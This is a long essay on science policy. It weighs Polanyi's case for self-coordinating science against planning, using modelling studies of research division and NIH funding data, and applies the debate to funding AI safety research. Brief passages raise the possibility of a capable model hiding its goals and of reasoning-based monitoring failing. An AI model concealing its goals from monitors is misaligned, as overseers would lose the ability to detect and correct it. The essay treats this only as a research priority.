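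Polanyi's conclusion was more sweeping: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He allowed some exceptions. In an emergency, scientists might all willingly turn to tasks of public interest. A society could also stop a whole branch of science, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics. He also set aside the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories. Fehér explains that Polanyi thought applied science lacked a coherent body of basic ideas, so outsiders could set its tasks without doing harm.

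These exceptions cover radar, most drug development and much of the work Bernal wanted done. Polanyi was defending pure research, mostly in universities, so quoting him against a programme to develop a vaccine stretches his argument.

### The Royal Society's list of neglected subjects

Polanyi's main evidence that central coordination fails was an episode he took part in. The University Grants Committee distributed state money to British universities. By his account, in the summer of 1945 it asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to help ensure that science developed in a balanced way. The physicist Sir Charles Darwin, who signed the request, was concerned about "rare" subjects that needed expert study in only one or two places. Universities seemed to be making appointments according to fashion, and some important subjects were losing out. The society's specialist committees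 were to list the neglected subjects and keep revising the lists.

Polanyi wrote to one of the society's secretaries to object. He thought a university served science best by hiring the most eminent person it could attract, whatever their subject. Manchester had chosen four professors of physics this way, each in a subject that was rare at the time: Schuster in spectroscopy, Rutherford in radioactivity, Bragg in X-ray crystallography and Blackett in cosmic rays.

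Polanyi nevertheless helped to compile the chemistry list. He found it so vague and trivial that he told the committee's chairman he would not support it at his own university. Darwin himself called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". After a year, the society sent universities a letter singling out seven proposals for new schools of research. The chemistry committee had asked for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, who was the university's professor of physical chemistry.

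Polanyi compared the episode to the failures from which physicists derive laws. He argued that because no body was better qualified than the Royal Society, its failure showed that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science.

One committee exercise can't support so strong a conclusion. The society's own account, in *Notes and records of the Royal Society of London*, starts with a meeting of seventeen Fellows on 10 May 1945, called at Darwin's suggestion. The physiologist A. V. Hill then drew up a memorandum about subjects for which universities made little or no provision. Eminent scientists were therefore themselves worried that subjects were being neglected, and the episode tested whether they could steer their colleagues by advice. They had no money to offer and no say over appointments, and the universities took little notice. This shows that advice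 has little influence, but not that the committees chose the wrong subjects, since the only way to learn that was to set up the schools and see what they achieved.

Polanyi's alternative of hiring the most eminent candidate is also flawed, because it can keep a neglected subject neglected indefinitely. It works well for a subject that already has a scientist of Rutherford's stature, but a subject in which nobody has ever offered posts will produce few eminent candidates.

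By 1962 Polanyi believed that the movement to guide science towards public needs had "petered out". That judgement seems to have been premature, since British research budgets now include national priorities.

### Baker and the Society for Freedom in Science

Like Polanyi, the Oxford zoologist John Baker opposed Bernal. He published a criticism of Bernal's book in 1939, and in 1940 he wrote to 49 scientists proposing a society to defend pure science and freedom in research. According to a pamphlet by the Society for Freedom in Science (1953), Baker, Polanyi and the botanist Arthur Tansley met in early 1941 to draft the society's principles. Nature refused to publish them. By 1953 the society had 224 members, less than half its wartime number.

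The society's principles were milder than Polanyi's conclusion. The society thought universities should control their own appointments and distribute the public research money they received, and that their researchers should be free to choose problems within their subjects. It did not object to teams working on a set problem, as long as joining one did not become a usual condition of getting a university post.

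Baker accepted planning and teamwork for following up an original discovery, according to Paddock's *Science and the Planned State*, a review of Baker's 1945 book of the same name. But he thought nobody could plan the discovery itself, because too much depended on chance. This is a more useful rule than Polanyi's, and it fits the wartime record. Baker's evidence against Soviet planning was weaker. He noted that a list of the 27 most important discoveries made between the wars included none from the Soviet Union, but poverty or terror could also explain their absence.

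### One picture, with every piece in view

Real research differs from a jigsaw puzzle, whose pieces all belong to one picture. Fehér points out that the analogy works only if science is a logically coherent body of principles, a view she thinks was already somewhat obsolete when Polanyi relied on it. For example, if two schools of psychologists disagree about what counts as an explanation, they will also disagree about whether a piece fits.

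A defender of Polanyi could reply that helpers need only see whether a piece fits its neighbours, and that experiments will reveal any piece somebody has forced into place. This is a good reply where experiments settle disputes fairly quickly, but in other fields a group can build a large section of the wrong picture before anyone notices.

The pieces of a puzzle are also visible to everyone working on it, whereas laboratories often leave failed experiments unpublished and companies keep valuable results to themselves. Polanyi recognized that scientists need to see each other's work, since he began by arguing that isolated scientists would stop making progress. His argument for leaving researchers alone therefore applies only if they publish their results.

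### Scientific opinion as a closed elite

Polanyi pictured scientists cooperating freely with nobody in charge, but real science has professors, referees and apprentices. Fehér finds this picture inconsistent with the hierarchy he approved of. She also calls his view elitist, because he did not allow the public to judge pure science even by its practical results.

Polanyi argued in defence that scientists exercise authority over each other, and that nobody stands above a scientist who has finished training. He also pointed to the physicist Max Planck, whose quantum theory took eleven years to win acceptance but eventually gave him a standing close to Newton's. Planck's case shows that scientific opinion can correct itself, but we can't tell much from it about how often this happens, because people who gave up after being ignored leave few traces.

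*Saving Science* (Sarewitz, 2016) describes a mistake that outsiders helped correct. In 1992 the US Congress gave the Army $210 million for breast cancer research, largely through an accident of budgeting. The Army let patient activists help choose the projects. One of the first grants funded Dennis Slamon's work on a drug aimed at a specific biological target. Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had rejected the project several times because the conventional wisdom was that such drugs would not work. Slamon's work led to Herceptin, one of the most important advances in breast cancer treatment in recent decades. He said the activists were "absolutely, unequivocally" the reason the Army was open to ideas like his.

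Scientists still reviewed the Army's grants, so the case is not evidence against peer review itself. It suggests that scientific opinion does less damage when applicants can go to a second funder that does not share all its assumptions.

### Does free science lose touch with need and truth?

Sarewitz, who studies science policy, draws a much broader lesson and calls Vannevar Bush's claim that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects" a beautiful lie. He argues that science advances fastest when someone steers it towards solving problems, and that unsteered science tends to become unreliable as well as useless.

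His main evidence comes from the American defence department. The first jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours and used far more fuel than piston engines, but the military paid to improve them for decades because it wanted faster aircraft. Military investment was also vital to eleven of the thirteen technologies behind the iPhone. The history of computer science is the most damaging to Polanyi because, if he is right about it, an outside authority shaped a science. When research failed to keep up with military needs, the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency essentially created the academic discipline by funding work at MIT, Stanford and other institutions.

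Several scientists replied in The New Atlantis' *Must Science Be Useful?*. The physicist Michael Merrifield noted that the World Wide Web came out of a particle physics laboratory and that Wi-Fi uses a lot of technology that radio astronomers developed. He also quoted J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron, on surgeons' use of X-rays to locate bullets. Thomson said that applied research on the problem might have produced better probes, but that nobody could imagine it leading to X-rays. The biologist Stephen Curry added antibiotics, nuclear fission and plate tectonics to the list of advances that came from curiosity.

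Lists like these show that both routes can work, but not which works better, because neither side counts its failures. Sarewitz's own examples are mixed. He thinks the Pentagon has lost much of its ability to innovate. Fran Visco, the activist who did most to create the Army's cancer programme, concluded after twenty years that its main beneficiaries were scientists, not patients.

Sarewitz argues that research becomes unreliable when it loses contact with technology, which shows quickly whether an idea works. But the troubled fields he names include metastatic cancer, climate change and diet, which people study largely for practical reasons, so it is odd to blame their problems on too much curiosity. A more likely cause is that these subjects are complicated and slow to give clear answers. Jeff Tsao and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, who also replied to him in The New Atlantis, point out that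 even physicists took many wrong turns when their fields were young. Bringing in users will help most when they can tell whether a result works, as an air force can with an engine but someone following dietary advice usually cannot.

### The market analogy

Polanyi compared self-coordination to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", with scientists adjusting to published results as buyers and sellers adjust to prices. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, sees an unresolved tension between science as a marketplace and as a traditional community. A shopkeeper can sell whatever customers will buy, but a scientist has to train under a master and satisfy colleagues who may refuse to publish the work. Polanyi tried to avoid this tension by treating the market as a lower form of the principle that coordinates scientists.

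Shapin, in the London Review of Books, criticizes Polanyi for expecting the threat to scientific freedom to come from socialist planners, even though he had worked as a consultant to industry, and for not foreseeing how far business interests would determine which research could go ahead. Baker was more alert to this danger and listed commercial temptation among the threats to freedom in science, as The Spectator (1942) noted in its review.

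The market analogy also hides a gap in the argument. Prices carry some information about what people want, at least if they can pay. A published result helps a scientist see what might be solved next, and scientific opinion indicates how much colleagues would admire the work, but neither reflects how many people have malaria. Polanyi would not have seen this as a defect, because he wanted to advance science as a whole and believed the public would pay for understanding. But scientists can coordinate themselves as well as he claimed and still neglect urgent problems.

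### A puzzle with a deadline

Polanyi asked how to finish a whole puzzle as fast as possible. AI safety researchers need one part of the picture, the part that is enough to prevent serious harm, and they need it by a date that depends on how quickly companies build more capable systems. People who work wherever the pieces are fitting may fill in most of the picture and leave that part until last. Suppose it is easy to publish papers on the visible mistakes of small models, and hard to make any progress on whether a very capable model is hiding its goals. Scientists who follow professional rewards will tend to study the visible mistakes. A funder could reasonably pay extra for work on hidden goals without telling anyone how to do it.

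This comes close to Polanyi's exception for emergencies, in which he imagined scientists willingly applying their gifts to a public task. Many safety researchers entered the field because of its aim, so they need much less direction than a physicist drafted into weapons work. But they can share an aim without knowing which problem is most urgent, and each may assume that somebody else is working on the dullest one.

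Polanyi's model depends on scientists seeing one another's results, and this is where AI safety departs from it most. Frontier AI companies keep some important findings and most of their model weights private, so a university group may be working on a technique that a company has already abandoned. Giving the group more freedom would not help, because it still could not see the company's results. It would help more if companies published their findings and gave outside researchers access to their models.

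Privacy also affects who is competent to choose the next step. Often that person is a company researcher who can experiment on the newest model, but the researcher's managers can overrule the choice. A government official choosing methods from outside would know even less than the managers. If so, Polanyi's argument counts against detailed direction by both companies and governments.

AI safety researchers share only some common standards. Specialists in machine learning and computer security can judge whether a safety experiment was done competently, but they have no agreed way to judge whether it makes a future system less dangerous, which is what researchers in the field most want to know. The chains of overlapping expertise are also weak in places. For example, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom write papers together, even though they study many of the same systems.

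Unpredictability remains a strong reason for freedom in alignment and interpretability, and a weaker one in testing models for known dangers.

### Rationing attention on arXiv

Self-coordination also fails when there are too many results to read. In physics, mathematics and computer science, researchers follow each other's work largely through arXiv, a server where they post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then again in two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

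On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, in large part because of AI tools. There used to be a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, so moderators had to restrain only the few who went far beyond it. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

It followed narrower measures. The Decoder reported that arXiv had already required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. In July CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to nonexistent papers, could be suspended for a year.

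The two-paper limit is a mild form of central control by a body that researchers help to run. It leaves them free to choose their aims, problems and methods, and which two papers to submit. But Polanyi wanted referees to reject bad work so that journals would not be swamped, whereas the limit excludes any third paper, whether careful or worthless.

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record. She argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can sometimes get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. Her objection is a strong one, but self-coordination works only if somebody reads the papers, and the number of readers has not doubled in two years. Posting everything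 would move the sorting from arXiv's moderators to each reader.

The rule also affects researchers unevenly because it applies to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Ten people taking turns could post twenty papers a month, while someone working alone could post two. That matters for small AI safety groups, which may have several short negative results that would save other people time. The groups can combine these results into one paper, but a reader looking for a particular failure may then be less likely to find it.

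## How many approaches a field should pursue at once

Polanyi's jigsaw analogy doesn't settle how many helpers should work on each part of the puzzle. If they all work on the most promising part, they delay the rest and may make no progress on that part either. If they spread out too thinly, nobody finishes the hard parts. Since 1990, philosophers of science have built mathematical models of this choice. These models help show when scientists who choose for themselves do better or worse than a planner.

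### Why ambition spreads scientists out

In the 1920s and 1930s, Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move looked hopeless, because geophysicists had apparently shown that the forces required were impossibly large. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, used this case to distinguish what is reasonable for one scientist from what is good for a field. Geology benefited from having someone work on Wegener's theory, even if du Toit was wrong to back it on the evidence of the time.

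Kitcher, who later proposed well-ordered science, then imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the better method, they all use X-rays, and no one finds the structure if that method fails.

Now suppose the chemists are "ruthless egoists" who care only about winning a prize. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning, so a chemist's chance is the method's probability of success divided by the number of people using it. As the X-ray group grows, each member's chance shrinks, until someone would do better by switching to model-building. Selfish chemists therefore spread out across the two methods, and under some conditions they come very close to the best possible division with nobody in charge.

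Real scientists compete for something similar, since the first to make a discovery gets most of the credit. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explained this custom as a way of dividing resources among rival research programmes that most benefits society. But *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the custom discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, which matters a great deal if many published findings are false. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that credit depends on how news of a discovery spreads, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage.

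Kitcher also found a case in which ambition fails to spread scientists across methods. Some methods have very little chance of success until several people are working on them. A chemist who switches alone gains nothing, so in a large group everybody may stay with the popular method. Kitcher's remedy was to let laboratory heads move their whole staff at once. This is a limited form of central direction, and a funder could do the same by paying five people to start on a neglected method together.

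### Six researchers and two methods

An example based on one of Kitcher's formulas shows how much the division of labour can matter. Six researchers choose between methods A and B. With n people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5^n) and B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5^n). The 0.8 and 0.4 are the chances that A and B can work at all. The part in brackets is the chance that n people will succeed with a method that can work, and each extra person halves the chance that they fail with it.

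The methods are independent, so the failure of A would not change the chance that B succeeds. If their chances of success are a and b, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.7875 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.6325 |
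| 0 | 6 | 0.394 |

A planner who knew these numbers would put four people on A and two on B. A would then have a 0.75 chance of success and B a 0.3 chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.825. A fifth and sixth person would add little to A, because four people would probably find the answer if there is one.

If four credit-seekers work on A and two on B, one of the two on B will move to A, because that raises their share from 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 to 0.775 ÷ 5 = 0.155. The person left on B then has a share of 0.2 and no reason to leave, while anyone who left A to join them would see their share fall from 0.155 to 0.15. The group therefore settles at five and one, with a 0.82 chance of success. That is better than having everyone on A and only half a percentage point worse than perfect planning.

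### When everyone makes the same mistake

The results change if people have A and B the wrong way round. A planner who makes this mistake puts two people on A and four on B, and the chance of success falls to 0.75. Six credit-seekers who all make it settle with one on A and five on B, and the chance falls to 0.6325. The planner does better despite knowing no more than they do, because a planner who wants the group to succeed puts two people on the method that looks worse, while competition for credit leaves only one there.

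Now suppose the researchers make their mistakes independently. Each has a two-thirds chance of ranking the methods correctly, and none changes their mind on seeing what the others choose. As long as each method has at least one supporter, everyone works on the method they believe in, because neither becomes so crowded that its supporters leave. On average, four of the six choose A and two choose B, because they disagree. Averaged over all possible combinations of opinion, their chance of success is 0.809.

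A planner who is right two-thirds of the time and always trusts their own ranking gets 0.8. If the six researchers share a single opinion that is right two-thirds of the time, they get about 0.758. So letting researchers choose for themselves helps when their errors are independent, but it can do worse than planning when they all make the same error.

The advantage of freedom is small here, partly because the planner hedges. A planner who admitted not knowing which method was better could put three people on each and get 0.805 either way. One who put all six on the wrong method would get 0.394. The Human Brain Project took that kind of risk when it committed early to a single method. The example also assumes the planner is as likely to be right as any one researcher. If a central authority knows much less than the scientists, as Polanyi thought, the case for freedom is stronger.

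The methods themselves must also be independent for a split to be worthwhile, because a funder who pays for two approaches that would fail for the same reason has hedged less than it seems. Suppose that B can work only if A can, because both rest on the same assumption. The best choice is then to put all six people on A, which gives a 0.7875 chance of success, compared with 0.769 for four on A and two on B.

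### Whether researchers should hear less from each other

Researchers may share a mistake because they have all heard the same misleading result. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time in this example.

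When the four share their results, even the most optimistic one's estimate drops to 46%. They all go back to the old treatment, and since they learn nothing about the new one by working on the old, they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had not heard about the other test, that estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and the optimist would have tested the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated small groups in which everyone saw all the results, and others in which researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings took longer but settled on the better treatment more often. An unlucky run of results reached only a few researchers at a time, so somebody usually kept testing the better treatment. In a 2010 version of the model, researchers who started with strong opinions similarly kept the group from abandoning the better treatment too early.

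This counts against Polanyi's view that scientists coordinate better when they can all see each other's work. But *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that hearing less from each other helps researchers only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. In simulations of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was raised to 51%, and it had disappeared at 52.5%.

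Limiting communication gained larger groups little accuracy and made them much slower. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The group arranged in a ring reached it every time but took 1,977 rounds. Limiting communication helped most when there were few researchers, each round produced little data, and the treatments were almost equally effective.

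Sharing less data makes little sense when data is already scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as requiring more evidence before anyone drops a theory, or having some researchers continue to explore the less popular option. *Better than Best* reports a similar finding from another model. When people copied any approach that was better than their own, rather than always the best one available, a fully connected group could outperform a very sparsely connected one whose members always chose the best. A field can therefore keep several approaches going without restricting what researchers share.

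Zollman's main historical example has also held up poorly. Doctors spent decades treating stomach ulcers as a problem of excess acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was the main cause. In the usual story, many scientists were pursuing the bacterial theory until 1954, when a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach and nearly all of them abandoned it. Zollman thought Palmer's study had been too widely read and too convincing.

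Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this story against 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, searching only English-language work. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. Researchers had apparently abandoned the theory before Palmer published, so his study can't have turned most of them away. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a better example will be easy to find. When a misleading result spreads widely, more people have a chance to notice what is wrong with it.

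Zollman's model does not justify secrecy at AI companies. In a ring, each person's results reach two others, and the whole group can eventually adopt a good treatment. A company that shares its findings with nobody has left the network. Companies also have products to defend. Rosenstock and her co-authors mention a model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants only try to sway the others, and better-connected groups do better.

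### Followers and mavericks

In the models so far, researchers choose between two known options. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modeled scientists who do not yet know what the options are. Each of the 10,201 squares on their grid stood for one approach to a topic, with its own questions, instruments and background theories. Most squares were worthless, the valuable ones were clustered in two hills, and the simulated scientists could see only nearby squares.

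Some of these scientists were followers, who preferred squares that others had already explored, and others were mavericks, who avoided those squares. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had visited 17% of the valuable squares. The same number of mavericks visited 90% in 200 rounds. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, coverage rose to 28%. They concluded that mavericks stimulate followers to explore more, and that a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields, since being a maverick probably takes more resources.

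Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced much of this to a programming error in the simulation's code. A follower was supposed to move to an explored square only if it was more valuable than the current one, but the code also made it move to an equally valuable one. A follower alone on worthless ground therefore moved back and forth between the last two squares it had visited for the rest of the simulation.

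With the error corrected, mavericks did not help the followers. A hundred followers covered 23% of the valuable squares alone and 21% when they shared the grid with 50 mavericks. The mixed group still covered more in total, but only because of the squares the mavericks visited.

A field may still need both kinds of scientist. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original model's problems to its implausible assumptions and offers another model in which the mixture does help, with one restriction. Neither model is a sound basis for deciding what share of a budget to give to mavericks. In the original, research costs nothing and every visit to a square reveals its true value, whereas a funder's main difficulty is that research is expensive and its value is hard to judge.

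### Whether AI safety researchers err independently

Models like these can expose a hidden assumption or show that an effect is possible, but they can't show whether a real field meets the conditions for that effect. Nobody knows the equivalents of the 0.8 and the 0.4 for interpretability and its rivals. It is more practical to ask whether AI safety researchers tend to make the same mistakes, and several facts about the field would help answer that.

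Researchers who form their own views before looking for money may make fairly independent errors, but those who first work out what a funder likes take on the funder's errors. Since a few companies and one very large donor set much of the agenda, dozens of groups that look independent could be repeating a handful of judgements. That could be worse than open planning, because a planner who knows the whole field depends on one decision has a reason to hedge.

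Many AI safety researchers may also have learned which problems are important from the same few papers, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They seldom write papers with AI ethics researchers, so an assumption they share may go unchallenged.

Researchers who use the same tools can make the same errors, even if they disagree about much else. If most outside groups experiment on the same few open models, a peculiarity of one model could mislead all of them. If researchers ask the same AI system which ideas are promising, they could all overlook the same good ideas, while each thinks they have had an independent second opinion. A funder could measure this effect by checking whether proposals from researchers who use the same system are more alike than proposals from researchers who use different systems or none.

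A more direct test is to ask researchers privately, before they discuss the question with each other, which approaches they expect to work and how confident they are. They might agree because the evidence is good rather than because they share an error, so the funder would have to wait until some of the predictions are settled and then check whether the people who were wrong were mostly wrong in the same direction. This is feasible for questions that experiments can settle within a year or two, such as whether a monitoring technique still works on the next generation of models. It is much harder when the question is whether a technique would control a system far more capable than any that exists.

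It also matters whether the approaches would fail together. Two techniques that rely on reading a model's written reasoning are a poor hedge, because both fail if the reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing. Resilience to misuse is a better hedge, since a defence such as stronger computer security can limit the harm even if nobody learns to control a model's goals. A funder deciding how many approaches to support should therefore ask what each one depends on, and count two that share a critical assumption as little more than one.

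In his argument for credit-seeking, Kitcher also assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer once somebody found it, as chemists usually can with the structure of a molecule. Alignment research may not meet this condition. When researchers test whether a safeguard stops a known attack, the result is fairly clear, and competition for credit should spread them over different methods. But alignment researchers have no agreed test of success for very capable systems, so credit goes to whatever persuades their colleagues. An ambitious researcher then has less reason to try an unpopular method, because even if it worked, colleagues might not believe it.

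## How priorities get set in biomedical research

Most fields lack the data needed to model how scientists divide up problems. Biomedicine comes closest to having it, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, records what scientists propose, how reviewers score the proposals and what the funded scientists publish. Congress divides the NIH's budget, which exceeded $45 billion in 2022, among 27 institutes and centres, many of which cover a disease or an organ. Scientists propose most of the projects themselves, and panels of other scientists score them. Politicians and officials therefore have the most influence over how much money each disease gets, and researchers over which projects receive it.

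### Whether money follows need

In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared the NIH's 1996 spending on 29 diseases with the harm each did in the United States. The number of people with a disease did not predict its funding, but its total of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to early death or disability, explained 39% of the variation in funding between diseases.

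By then Congress had asked for a review of the NIH's priorities, and the reviewers had recommended giving more weight to disease burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison for 2006 and found no improvement. Burden now explained 33% of the variation in funding, and a disease with twice the burden of another got about 37% more money on average. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted, and depression $719 million less.

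Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, looked at 46 diseases and also asked how much each had received in the past. Burden alone explained 29% of the variation in 2019 funding, whereas funding in 2008 alone explained 88%. Once they took past funding into account, burden made no statistically significant difference. Diseases whose burden had grown since 2008 were hardly more likely to have gained money. Dividing their spending figures by their burden figures gives very different sums for each year of healthy life lost:

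| Disease | NIH spending, 2019 | DALYs lost in the US, 2019 | Spending per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | $3,037 million | 0.42 million | $7,300 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | $2,398 million | 2.03 million | $1,180 |
| Breast cancer | $709 million | 1.40 million | $505 |
| Depression | $578 million | 2.65 million | $218 |
| Lung cancer | $419 million | 4.19 million | $100 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $112 million | 5.02 million | $22 |

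Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found a weaker relationship than earlier studies had. Across 26 diseases, burden explained at most about 5% of the variation in NIH funding in 2019. Much of the difference is probably because the earlier studies compared logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very large budgets, while Carter and Gevorkian compared plain percentages. By contrast, *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* reports a strong relationship between funding and deaths and hospital stays for 107 diseases in 2008. These results are compatible, because a relationship can be real and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

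Some of the mismatch may be justified. AIDS does less harm in the United States than it used to, partly because research produced drugs that control it. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV research also led to treatments for hepatitis C. The NIH spent $196 million on malaria in 2019, although few Americans catch it. Funding diseases according to their burden on Americans would cut the research that Reiss and Kitcher found neglected. Money may also do more good where scientists have a promising lead than where the burden is largest. But Ballreich and colleagues doubt that the promising leads stayed with the same diseases for eleven years. They suspect that researchers and officials who have built their careers on a disease defend its budget.

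Congress did break with habit once, through targeted increases for dementia research that began around 2016. These account for most of the rise in NIH spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias, from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The increase shows that politicians can redirect research money quickly. It also weakened the match between funding and disease burden, since dementia's share of the burden had barely changed. According to Carter and Gevorkian, the increase came so suddenly that it overstretched NIH staff, and some researchers added a mention of Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it.

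### Lobbying by disease groups

Critics of disease lobbying fear that money goes to whichever patients are best organised. Data collected by Gillum and colleagues give this some support, since the income of a disease's charities helped to predict its NIH funding. However, donors and the NIH may both be responding to something else, such as hopes of a cure. Best (2012), in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found that advocacy shifted the distribution of funds. Advocacy also encouraged policymakers to compare diseases by common measures.

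*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) is the most detailed test, covering 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. Patients' groups lobbied Congress, which does not choose NIH grants but can add "soft earmarks" to its committee reports. These passages urge the NIH to do more about a disease without legally requiring it. Diseases with more lobbying got more soft earmarks, and those with more soft earmarks got more NIH money. The extra money came only through special types of grant that gave NIH officials some discretion.

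Hegde and Sampat also asked whether this influence misdirected the money. They found that groups lobbied more for diseases with a larger burden, and that lobbying was more likely to be associated with extra funding where the scientific prospects were good. They saw no strong evidence of distortion and concluded that lobbyists might be supplying useful information. That seems plausible for a rare disease, which few members of Congress will have heard of before a patient's family visits them.

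The result may depend on who is lobbying. The families of people with cystic fibrosis want research that works, so their interests are close to the public's. A company that lobbies about research on its own product may want to avoid certain findings, and the study gives no reason to think the company's influence would be as harmless. Lobbying also could not inform Congress about a disease whose patients are too ill, poor or ashamed to organise.

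### The price of changing direction

Money for a neglected disease achieves little if good scientists will not work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change topics. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a topic and invites proposals. Myers measured how similar each call was to scientists' earlier research and looked at who applied. Scientists were much less likely to apply when the topic was further from their own, and attracting them to even a slightly different one required a substantial increase in the funding they could expect.

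Some scientists did change topics in response to the calls, which is evidence against Polanyi's claim that nobody could shape the advance of science. The extra cost suggests that a ministry can't reassign researchers cheaply, but Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists than ordinary grants did, and that this might more than make up for the cost.

Myers studied established researchers, who would give up expertise, equipment and a reputation by changing topics. A student choosing a first topic has much less to lose and should take less money to attract. The study also shows who applied for a grant, which is weaker evidence of who stayed with the new topic after the money ran out.

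### Longer grants and fewer conditions

If redirecting scientists is expensive, a funder could pick good ones and leave them alone. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, does roughly this. In the 1990s it appointed investigators for five years at a time, let them change projects freely and made their first review lenient. Those who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. A standard NIH grant was shorter, and applicants had to describe a particular project and usually show early results.

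Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the two in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They studied 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who mostly relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes investigators, then compared how each group's work changed. By their preferred estimates, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output by 39% and the number of their papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%.

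The institute was trying to choose people who were about to do great things, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Its judges could read unpublished work and talk to colleagues, and no statistical adjustment based on past papers and prizes can fully account for what they learned. If the judges were good at spotting talent, their investigators would have pulled ahead even on NIH grants.

Azoulay and his co-authors replied that the Hughes investigators also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. This suggests only weakly that they were taking more risks, since people who publish 39% more papers will probably have about that many more failures anyway. Better evidence is that the investigators moved into new topics more often, which we would have less reason to expect if the committee had simply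 picked winners.

Hughes investigators also had more money and prestige than the others, so the study cannot isolate the effect of freedom. It is a good reason to try long, flexible grants with excellent scientists, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government gave such grants to thousands of ordinary scientists.

### Whether reviewers recognise good and new ideas

Long grants still require somebody to choose who gets them. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested how well NIH panels choose, using more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar past publications, funding and institutions, a grant scored one standard deviation worse led to 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The reviewers' scores therefore reflected information about the proposals beyond the applicants'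 records.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data the following year. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, since a proposal outside that range now has little chance of funding. Among these, the scores predicted which grants were more productive only slightly better than a coin toss. Both findings can be true, because reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one but struggle to rank the strong ones. When money is short, that ranking decides who gets funded.

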